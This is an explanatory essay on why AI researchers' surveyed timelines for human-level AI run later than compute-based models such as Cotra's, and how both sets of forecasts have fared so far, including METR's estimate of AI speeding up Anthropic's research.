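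A recent poll suggests that many AI researchers also doubt the models' main premise. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. About 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Yet 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least some researchers apparently expect AGI soon without believing that more computation and current methods will produce it. A sample of 103 is weak evidence, though, and the poll's definition of AGI is much looser than HLMI.

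### Who answers the survey

The researchers who answer might also differ from those who ignore the invitation. In 2024, 10% replied, down from 15% the year before. Grace notes in the FAQ that rates of around 10% are normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, but the sample can still be biased.

AI Impacts' 2023 invitation described the survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions about it. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The organisers looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common.

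A difference in response rates between groups affects the survey's dates only if those groups also expect different dates. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between most of the characteristics they checked and opinions about HLMI. The main exception was where people had studied. Invitees with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents.

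The effect on the published date is small. People with Asian degrees made up about 39% of the respondents whose region is known. Dividing by 0.84 suggests they should have made up about 46%. Multiplying those seven extra points by an 11-year difference would move the HLMI date earlier by less than a year.

The 11-year difference is as long as the gap between the Direct Approach's date and the survey's HLMI date. There is no obvious reason why people who studied in Asia would know the compute arguments better than their colleagues, so something else about a researcher's background can evidently move the date by as much as this explanation attributes to the compute arguments.

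According to Portfolio.hu, the 2024 sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies. They see unreleased systems and know how large the next training runs will be, so they are the most likely to have thought about computation. But there may be too few of them to change the result of a survey that counts everyone equally. Suppose the missing researchers are 5% of the field and all think HLMI is about to arrive. If everyone else's combined forecast follows an exponential curve with a median of 24 years, adding the missing researchers lowers the median to about 22. A better sample would therefore not change the date much. One could argue that these researchers' opinions should count for more because of what they know, but then the result would no longer be a survey of the field.

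There is also reason to think the survey's dates are too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. People who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it.

### Who builds the models

The same worry applies more strongly to the people who build compute models. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2100s has little reason to spend a year estimating when companies will be able to afford it, so modelers are partly self-selected for thinking AI might matter soon. Karnofsky agreed with critics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, and he accepted some risk of self-delusion in order to act early.

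His foundation, Open Philanthropy, tried to reduce that risk by asking outsiders to review its reports. Machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's model, for example. A later critique, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports behind his forecast, and that his probabilities were reasonable given those reports. This provides some reassurance about errors within the reports, but it doesn't show what models would have been built by people who never took an interest in the subject.

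The foundation also published a later forecast, Davidson's semi-informative priors model, which gives just a 20% chance of TAI by 2100. It paid for the AI Impacts survey too, and Grace and colleagues thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for their help. The survey's organisers and the model builders thus belong to overlapping circles. But the survey's numbers come from its respondents, and AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who published at certain venues, whatever they think about timelines.

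The survey is easier to check for bias than the compute models are, because its organisers have a list of the people who did not reply and can compare them with those who did. There is no list of people who could have built a compute model but did not, so nobody can estimate how much later the typical model date would be if they had.

### Testing the explanation directly

Survey organisers could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly divides AI researchers into two groups. Before answering the HLMI question, one group would read a short explanation of how compute models work, and the other would read an equally long text on an unrelated subject. The explanation would have to leave out the models' dates, because respondents might copy them. If the first group gave clearly earlier dates, unfamiliarity with the argument would be part of the reason for the gap. If the two groups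 gave the same dates, either most researchers already know the argument or it doesn't persuade them.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with AI researchers. In 2023 AI Impacts gave an extra example to half of the people who got a question about AI safety research, and it made no difference to their answers. AI Impacts has not tested an argument about computation in this way. Everyone in the forecasting tournament went through the same stages of discussion, so its results can't show what participants would have said without the arguments.

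The survey is large enough for the test. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who gave years for fixed probabilities, and estimated that the HLMI date had moved 12.5 years earlier (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). The 2022 group had only about 230 people. An experiment of similar size could therefore detect a shift as large as the 11 years between the Direct Approach and the 2023 HLMI date, though it would probably miss a shift of two or three years.

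A third group could make the result more informative. Its members would give their own forecasts for spending, algorithms and the computation required, see the date that a model calculates from them, and then decide whether to change their answer. Researchers who still gave a much later date than the model's would be rejecting the model itself, and the organisers could ask them why.

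## Fourth explanation: the two sides read the evidence differently

A researcher can understand a compute model, accept its forecasts for spending and hardware, and still think its date is decades too early. Participants in the forecasting tournament seem to have done this, since their answers stayed far below what the models gave when run with the participants' inputs. Anyone who accepts those forecasts but rejects the date must reject the model's assumptions about how AI progress works. Informed people disagree about whether computation is enough with methods like today's, whether AI will speed up AI research, and whether the inputs that let AI do the first tasks will also let it do the last.

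### Whether computation is enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose conference is one of the six venues AI Impacts draws on, published a survey of its community. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Press accounts changed the wording. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* says the question was about adding computing power and data to current models. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models. The original phrase covers every current approach, but it doesn't specify whether gradual improvements to those approaches count as scaling.

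Press reports put the sample at 475 people. About a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI theme drew a share in that range, the 76% figure is based on answers from about 150 to 260 people. Still, 76% is a large majority, and adding a few missing groups would be unlikely to reverse it.

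According to The Decoder, the researchers behind the report are sceptical because they think current systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot keep learning after training, and lack a human-like memory for past events. Among those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Symbolic techniques manipulate explicit rules and facts, which large language models mostly don't do.

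None of this gives a date, because AAAI asked only whether scaling would work. Suppose a researcher in 2025 gives scaling a 25% chance of producing AGI within ten years. Otherwise AGI has to wait for a discovery, and the wait is exponential with a median of 30 years. The overall chance after t years, once those ten have passed, is

> 0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

This reaches 50% after about 17.5 years, or around 2042, the same year as the latest HLMI forecast. With a median wait of 100 years for the discovery, the date is about 2083. So a person can think scaling will probably fail and still give a fairly early date. The date depends more on how long they expect to wait for the discovery.

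Cotra's premise is also weaker than the claim the AAAI respondents rejected. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said she was forecasting the cost of training one model that would transform the economy if many copies were in use. The model had to be general enough to do this, but "not necessarily full blown AGI". Her forecast also assumes that algorithms will keep improving, so it doesn't require today's methods to be sufficient.

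She defends the premise by arguing that know-how and computation can replace each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of her report, explains that a developer with no idea how to build a thinking machine could in principle rerun evolution and keep whatever works, using an enormous number of FLOP. Every insight about how to build one is then a way to get the same result with fewer FLOP, which the model already includes as algorithmic progress.

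A comparison in the review makes this look less convincing. A Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and that ships keep getting longer, so he predicts that spaceships will arrive in the year ships become as large as the moon. With suitable inputs, he gets 2052. The trend he measured is real, but spaceflight depended on someone inventing rockets. He could defend his forecast as Cotra does hers, by arguing that people could reach space by climbing a long enough ship stood on its end.

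Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had the same doubt and used the game of Go as a test. If better algorithms only save computation at a steady rate, old algorithms with somewhat more computation should match new ones. By his calculation, Cotra's rate implies that the methods of 2006 could play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. He thought this was plainly false, and that the methods that produce AGI will use computation quite differently.

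Mark Xu, replying to a similar objection, argued that each algorithm has a range within which more computation helps, beyond which returns fall steeply. Old and new algorithms perform fairly similarly within the older algorithm's range, and new ones matter largely because they extend it. Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that people tend to find new methods once they have enough computation to experiment with, so growth in hardware leads to much of the progress in software.

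Chess gives some evidence on the relative importance of hardware and software. Paul Christiano, who helped with Cotra's report, worked out what it would take to win the 1995 computer chess championship with later technology. Modern algorithms would have let a team win with about 50 times less computation than the actual winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware mattered much more. But he noted that software looks far more important if the aim is to reach the 2015 level of play, because the old programs hardly improve with more computation beyond a certain point.

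The chess result supports Cotra for tasks that existing methods can already do to some degree, because researchers can measure and extrapolate the algorithmic gains, but it supports the sceptics for tasks that existing methods cannot do at any size, where there is no gain to measure. The two sides disagree about whether TAI or HLMI belongs in the first group, and past efficiency data cannot settle this. The sceptics' doubt does not specifically favour later dates. Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did because he thought a new method would probably need less computation than her anchors suggest.

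### How Cotra combined her estimates

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. He mainly criticised the model's treatment of hardware prices, algorithms and spending, rather than its estimates of the compute requirement. Like Hobbhahn, he objected to Cotra's use of single numbers for these inputs. Cotra herself had called these numbers "much more tentative and unstable" than her estimates of the requirement.

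Barnett also thought her hardware forecast was too optimistic. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, although over the previous decade it had halved about every 3.5 years. Over 22 years, computation would become about 450 times cheaper at her rate but only about 80 times cheaper at the slower one. He gave about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too early.

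He concluded that both changes together would make the forecast wider and later. Before reading the report, he had expected AI in very roughly 10 to 100 years, and afterwards he saw little reason to narrow that range. One reader pointed out that prices for general computing may be a poor guide because chips designed for AI were improving faster. Astral Codex Ten suggested in 2022 that new chips had made her 2.5-year rate look good.

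David Roodman criticized how Cotra built the compute requirement. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his April 2020 review, in which his main reservation was about the draft's "ecumenical" approach. Cotra weighted each anchor and mixed the distributions, as if one of them was right and nobody yet knew which. One could instead treat the anchors as noisy measurements of a single quantity and combine them.

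The method of combining estimates greatly affects the width of the forecast. Take two estimates centred on 10³¹ and 10³⁷ FLOP, each with a standard deviation of three factors of ten. Mixing them equally gives a standard deviation of about 4.2 factors of ten, while treating them as independent measurements gives only about 2.1. Mixing seems safer here, because the anchors rest on rival ideas about how learning works and are hardly independent measurements. Both methods give a median of 10³⁴ in this example, but with unequal weights the medians could differ too.

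In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for limiting the range of plausible dates, not for picking one. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* makes the related point that Yudkowsky mostly attacked assumptions about how people will develop transformative AI that the biological anchors report explicitly doesn't make. If the anchors only set limits, a survey date 10 or 20 years after the model's median doesn't contradict the model.

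### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The newer models assume that AI will do a growing share of AI research, which brings the milestones forward. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent statement of this case. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model centres on this feedback.

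They measure the strength of the feedback with r, the returns to research effort, which applies once AI does all the research. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. Progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

Small differences in the strength of the feedback have large effects. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If every doubling takes as long as the last, ten doublings take five years. If each takes 20% less time than the one before, ten take about 2.2 years, and if each takes 20% more, they take about 13 years.

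Chan and colleagues cite estimates from the history of three areas of AI research that put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. They admit that the data are limited and the model is stylized.

They also list possible obstacles. Researchers need computation for experiments, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they must. A training run can take three months or more, and better ideas do not automatically shorten it. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times faster.

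The surveyed researchers take an intermediate view. They gave an even chance that the argument that automated research would speed up technology more than tenfold in under five years was right. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about the pace of global technological progress, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that it would have increased dramatically two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance after thirty years. Neither median had changed since 2016.

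The 20% and the even chance differ partly because the two answers cover different lengths of time. A smooth curve through 20% at two years and 80% at thirty gives about 35% at five years and reaches 50% after about nine. The argument also starts from AI already doing nearly all research, and companies might take some time after HLMI to hand that research over. Respondents therefore seem to have found the mechanism plausible but expected it to work more slowly than the argument claims. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight.

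The sharper disagreement is over whether AI will automate AI research well before it can do everything else, as it must for the feedback to bring HLMI forward. Chan and colleagues expect it to, because AI research takes place on computers, often has clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. The surveyed researchers expect the occupation of AI researcher to be automated later than HLMI. Anyone who holds that view has no reason to expect the feedback to bring HLMI forward by much.

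This disagreement can explain part of the gap between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the survey's 2042, because the project's model relies on the feedback. It cannot explain why the Direct Approach's date is 11 years earlier than the 2023 HLMI forecast, because the Direct Approach does not include that feedback.

### Whether the last tasks yield like the first

Compute models are built on the assumption that the last tasks to be automated will need more of the same inputs as earlier ones. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI gives reasons to doubt this for physical work. Writers rarely spell out the everyday knowledge they assume their readers share, and a system that only watches video can't learn the effects of its own actions. On this view, practical common sense comes from interacting with the world. Of the respondents who chose this theme, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the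 future of AI research, and 20% thought that such research requires actual robots.

Physical experience affects the arithmetic because it takes calendar time. Cotra's formula counts the seconds of experience a system needs, but a computer can process them faster than a person lives them. Cotra notes that a system with a long horizon would need to run thousands of steps of computation per second, since its training would otherwise take too long. A robot folding real laundry can't speed up like that. If it needs a million attempts at a task that lasts an hour, one robot needs 114 years and a thousand robots need about six weeks. The developer runs short of robots or good simulations, and extra FLOP help only with the simulations.

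Rare cases raise a similar problem. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 attempts takes ten times as much experience to learn as one that comes up once in 1,000. AI would learn the rarer case a year later if experience grows tenfold a year along with effective compute, but more than six years later if experience depends on a fleet of robots that doubles every two years. Both sides could therefore agree on how fast computation grows and still disagree by decades about when AI will learn the last few tasks.

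The modelers have replies. Cotra thought that systems trained with quick feedback could take over much repetitive but dexterous factory work, such as tying knots, gluing and folding. Older robots failed at this work because objects vary slightly, and learning from examples is a natural way to handle that variation. AAAI's chapter emphasizes bodies but concludes that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles so far to human-level robots. If AI automates research first, it can also help design the robots. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes that scenario, in which AI improves itself to superintelligence in 2027 and robots build more robots in 2028.

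That reply depends on how much intelligence speeds up work in the physical world. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, write that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because someone would still have to run slow experiments, set up supplies of special materials and comply with regulations. They also say that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The modelers therefore have less evidence to support their confidence about the last tasks to be automated than their confidence about coding.

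Doubts about whether AI can learn tacit skill might explain the survey's late dates. Doubts about manual skill probably don't, since respondents most often named computer and mathematical work as the last to be automated. Few texts record a mathematician's sense of which problems are worth a year's work, and feedback on that judgment can take a decade. In Cotra's terms, that is a very long horizon, which would raise the model's compute requirement without changing its logic.

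### What requirement would make the survey right

One can run a compute model backwards to see what the survey's dates imply. In a compute model, 2042 is the median date if a developer's effective compute in 2042 equals the median estimate of the requirement. The same goes for 2098, the latest FAOL date. The results need a scale for comparison, and Astral Codex Ten gives these central values and weights for Cotra's anchors, all in FLOP with the algorithms of 2020:

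| Anchor | Requirement | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% |

These are round numbers. Cotra's medians for the three network anchors are as high as about 10³⁸, and the later retrospective gives 10⁴⁵ for the evolution anchor. The last row is her allowance for all six anchors being wrong.

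On the supply side, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years from then on, up to 1% of GDP. With an economy of $20 trillion in 2022 growing at 3% a year, spending reaches that ceiling in 2042, at about $360 billion, and afterwards grows only as fast as the economy. If hardware prices and the FLOP needed for a given result both halve every 2.5 years, each has improved about 450-fold by then:

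> 3.6 × 10¹¹ dollars × (10¹⁷ × 450) FLOP per dollar × 450 ≈ 7 × 10³³ FLOP

The 2098 date is based on hardware improvement ending in 2070, as Cotra assumed, and algorithmic improvement ending after a ten-thousandfold gain. Cotra also capped algorithmic gains, but her caps differed between anchors.

The table adds three other schedules. The cautious one uses Barnett's 3.5-year halving time for hardware prices and a three-year halving time for the compute that algorithms need. It caps spending at 0.1% of GDP, assumes 2% economic growth, and keeps the same limits on hardware and algorithms. The last two schedules start from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and use Epoch AI's later estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. Combined with Cotra's growth in spending and hardware, this makes effective compute grow about 8.3-fold a year until 2030, when spending stops rising. After that, one schedule slows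 algorithmic progress to 30% a year and has hardware prices halve every 3.5 years. The other keeps the threefold algorithmic progress and the 2.5-year halving time for hardware prices, and neither has a later ceiling.

| Growth of effective compute | Requirement that gives 2042 | Requirement that gives 2098 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious inputs | 10³² | 10³⁶ |
| Cotra's inputs | 10³⁴ | 10³⁹ |
| Fast growth to 2030, then everything slows | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁶ |
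| Fast growth to 2030, then only spending stops rising | 10³⁹ | 10⁷³ |

The HLMI date of 2042 is consistent with the compute model. In the first three rows it implies a compute requirement close to Cotra's brain-based anchors, and in the last row one between the long-horizon and evolution anchors. A respondent who answered 2042 could accept the whole model but expect slower growth or a longer horizon than the modelers do. The HLMI dates from earlier surveys, 2047 and 2060, are also consistent with the model.

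Cotra's model can also produce Adamczewski's merged date of 2073, but only with fairly cautious settings. When Astral Codex Ten reran the model with slower hardware, less spending and different weights, the median moved only to about 2065, partly because the rerun also assumed faster algorithms. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's own conservative settings give a median of 2090 and a 60% chance of TAI by 2100.

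The 2098 date is therefore possible within a compute model. With cautious inputs, it matches the long-horizon anchor, but those inputs assume that algorithms improve by 26% a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated a threefold gain. With Cotra's inputs, the date requires half the probability to lie above 10³⁹ FLOP. She put only about 20% there, made up of the evolution anchor and the 10% she allowed for being wrong. If growth is fast until 2030 and then slows sharply, the requirement has to exceed even the retrospective's higher figure for evolution. In the last row, it exceeds 10⁵² FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for that anchor, by a factor of 10²¹.

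Under Cotra's inputs, every source of growth in effective compute except the economy has reached its ceiling by 2070, so effective compute then doubles only about every 23 years. It rises by a factor of 2.3 between 2070 and 2098, which is tiny compared with the 17 orders of magnitude across which the requirement could lie. A forecaster would therefore put hardly any probability on those 28 years. A median of 2098 would mean close to a 50% chance that there is enough compute by 2070 and close to a 50% chance that there will not be enough for centuries, if ever.

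The FAOL answers look somewhat like this, with one large group nearly certain it will happen by the end of the century and another putting the probability near zero. People in the second group need not have any particular number of FLOP in mind. If they accept the recent growth rates, they must think something other than computation will hold back the last occupations, such as a missing idea, slow physical experience, or feedback that takes years to arrive. Better estimates of the training requirement would then give them no reason to change their answer.

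## How both sides' forecasts have fared so far

Nobody can score the main forecasts yet, because none of TAI, SAR, HLMI or FAOL has happened. But survey respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do dozens of narrower tasks, and the compute models depended on forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Enough of these predictions can now be checked to show where each side tends to go wrong.

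If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of their milestones should arrive before the median dates and half after, so a single early or late arrival doesn't show that a median date was wrong. A long run of misses in one direction suggests poor calibration, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a single advance in language models can bring forward many milestones at once.

### The survey's narrower milestones

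For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. The combined forecasts gave 33 of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The table lists eight tasks and one occupation, with dates from the 2023 wave and the first wave, in 2016.

| Milestone | Date for an even chance | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 (2016 wave) | reached early |
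| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 (2016 wave) | reached early |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | by 2028 (2023 wave) | probably reached early |
| Fine-tune a language model without help | by 2028 (2023 wave) | probably reached early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 (2016 wave) | reached about 25 years early |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2050 (2023 wave) | claimed in November 2026 |
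| Beat the best Go players after playing no more games than they have | about 2034 (2016 wave) | open |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | about 2022 (2016 wave), by 2033 (2023 wave) | later than the first forecast |
| Drive a truck | 2027 (2016 wave), later in 2022 and 2023 | only on some routes |

The survey's 2034 forecast for Go is the easiest of these to misread. It was for an AI that learns from as few games as a professional does. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but it had practised on vastly more games than any person could play, so its win did not meet the survey's condition.

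The Putnam is a clearer case. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek graded the answers itself and the exam was already public, but the margin is large. Mother Jones, in an article otherwise cautious about AI forecasts, describes the leading models as already superhuman at mathematics.

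Assessing the two software tasks takes more judgment because nobody seems to have run the survey's exact tests. According to METR's measurements, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 80% reliable by early 2026 on software tasks that take a person four hours. With a year to prepare and repeated attempts, a lab could very likely get such a system to fine-tune a small language model or build a working payment site.

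The Millennium Prize problem matters most because its forecast date was so late. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 a mathematician employed by Anthropic announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the prize problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A successful check would remove the usual worry about a hidden gap. People still have to confirm that the definitions in the code match the real hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prizes only after publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

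The result is still unconfirmed, but the evidence for it is unusually easy to check. If it is correct, it came about 24 years before the date forecast in the survey. Whether it meets the milestone is still debatable, because a mathematician worked on it with the AI.

Progress on physical tasks looks different. Companies have published videos of robots folding clothes since 2024, but a video doesn't show that a robot can work as fast as a shop employee. Driverless trucks began hauling freight on a route in Texas in 2025, but that is a long way from doing a truck driver's whole job more cheaply on any road.

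The digital milestones in the table mostly came early, and the physical ones are running late. The respondents' revisions fit this pattern less well. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the new waves. Only about four of the 39 tasks clearly need a robot, so at least 11 of those 15 were digital.

Part of that delay comes from the survey's format. The organisers kept asking about every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already done it, and respondents answered in years from now, so they couldn't give a date in the past. Translation could therefore get a later date in 2023 than in 2016 even if AI had mastered it in between. Other tasks moved later because their original date had passed or was close and AI still couldn't do them. The count of 15 includes both kinds of task.

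The forecasts for the four occupations are easier to interpret. Between 2016 and the later waves, the dates moved later for surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson, which all involve handling things or dealing with people in person, and earlier for AI researcher, a job done mostly on a computer.

The size of the forecasting misses matters more to the gap between the two methods than their number. Laundry is a few years behind its first forecast, while the Putnam milestone came about 25 years early. The large early misses are in mathematics, and respondents in 2023 named computer and mathematical work most often as the last to be automated. The record therefore weakens one reason for FAOL dates around 2100. It gives much less reason to change HLMI dates, because those depend on the slowest task, and the delays with laundry and trucks suggest that the slowest tasks may be physical. SAR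 requires no physical work, so the record is compatible with a very early SAR date.

### Cotra's growth rates

Cotra's model made predictions that anyone can now compare with the data. In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, which uses similar inputs. He took his figures from Epoch AI, which had data for 2020 to 2025 and projections based on companies' plans. Astral Codex Ten applies his results to Cotra:

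| Yearly growth | Cotra's assumption | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the total growth she expected divided by her rate for algorithms. Physical computation alone happened to grow as much as she expected from all sources combined.

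She and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the enormous data centers of the past few years. Their forecasts of physical computation were too low, partly because they left out the length of training runs, but their bigger error was in algorithms.

Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at Cotra's rate and about 140,000-fold at the later rate. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens the wait, counted from 2020, from about 22 years to 13. Correcting the growth in computation as well shortens it to a little under 12 years, or until about 2032.

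The image classifiers behind Cotra's estimate all had to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found the simplest improvements for it, while the most advanced systems still had much more room to improve. Her choice of test and her downward adjustment therefore both pushed the date later.

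The blogger Nostalgebraist, one of Cotra's critics, had nearly spotted this. He argued that her whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computation, would continue. Astral Codex Ten disagrees, because AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. But Nostalgebraist also said in passing that Cotra had based her forecast for algorithms on one paper and had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

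Yudkowsky's objection has a mixed record too. He expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, and so far none has. The biggest change has been models that do more computation while answering, which changed the trend in task lengths around 2024 without replacing the existing approach. He also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people would look for something better. If current forecasts are right, AI will arrive by then, but through the existing approach rather than the new method he expected.

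Astral Codex Ten's retrospective calls Cotra's conclusion twenty years too late, but AI of the kind she was forecasting doesn't exist yet, so that verdict depends on the newer forecasts it compares hers with being right. The data show that her growth rates were too low, but can't yet show whether her estimates of the compute required were right. If those estimates were too low, correcting only the growth rates would give a date that is too early.

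There is a little evidence so far about how much compute transformative AI requires. Starting from 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute passed 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025. It had passed the lifetime anchor, set at 10²⁴ FLOP with a weight of 5%, well before then, even counting only physical computation, and no transformative system appeared. At the same rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon version of the brain anchor, set at 10³⁰ FLOP with a weight of 20%, around 2027. Astral Codex Ten considers that version already ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, yet they haven't transformed the economy. That argument depends on the length of a task matching the time an AI waits for feedback in training, and the two can differ.

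In 2022, Cotra's date of 2052 and the survey's date of 2060 were only eight years apart. If she had used the later growth rates, her model would have given a date in the early 2030s, almost thirty years before the survey's. The two methods seemed to agree mostly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

### Forecasts by the tournament and the expert panel

The 2022 forecasting tournament did worse than Cotra on the same inputs. Its superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost about $35 million by the end of 2024 and about $100 million by 2030. But in April 2023, within a year of the tournament, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

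The tournament's forecasts for algorithms were also low, at most a 1.7-fold gain a year, compared with the threefold gain that Crox took from Epoch AI. Combining the fastest growth the experts allowed for with Cotra's forecast for chip prices gives growth in effective compute of about 2.7-fold a year, a quarter of the later figure. The tournament's growth rates cover decades, so a long slowdown could still bring the average down to them, but there has been no sign of one so far.

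The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

Forecasts from LEAP, the panel that put AGI at 2050, similarly lagged behind AI progress in coding. The median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a coding benchmark in 2026, although it had already scored 33% on one set of problems. Some panelists evidently had outdated information about what AI could do.

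These errors only partly discredit the late dates. In Hadshar's runs of the Direct Approach, the tournament forecasters' expectation of slower growth explained only a small part of their disagreement with the model. Most of the rest came from doubts about the model itself, which can't be settled with data on spending or algorithms. Still, the forecasters underestimated every measurable input and several results, so outsiders have less reason to rely on their judgment about those doubts.

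### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Since 2023, AI capabilities have grown faster than a straight-line trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it tested: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit almost as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

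A new kind of AI model could cause such a speed-up even if AI did not help with the research. The newer compute models also predict that AI will speed up its own development. METR set out to measure this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a report in the Argentine press, says that Anthropic shared data on training, computation and the test results of unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 staff.

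METR reported that Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The comparison covers only well-specified tasks. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included data from newer models, so a few recent results noticeably change the estimate.

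METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but warned that its estimate of AI's share, about 80%, was very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), the figure Lifland and colleagues used. Applying the same calculation to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup gives 1.2 to 2.4.

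In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model reported much larger gains, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The two numbers can both be roughly right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast but the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the whole process goes about twice as fast.

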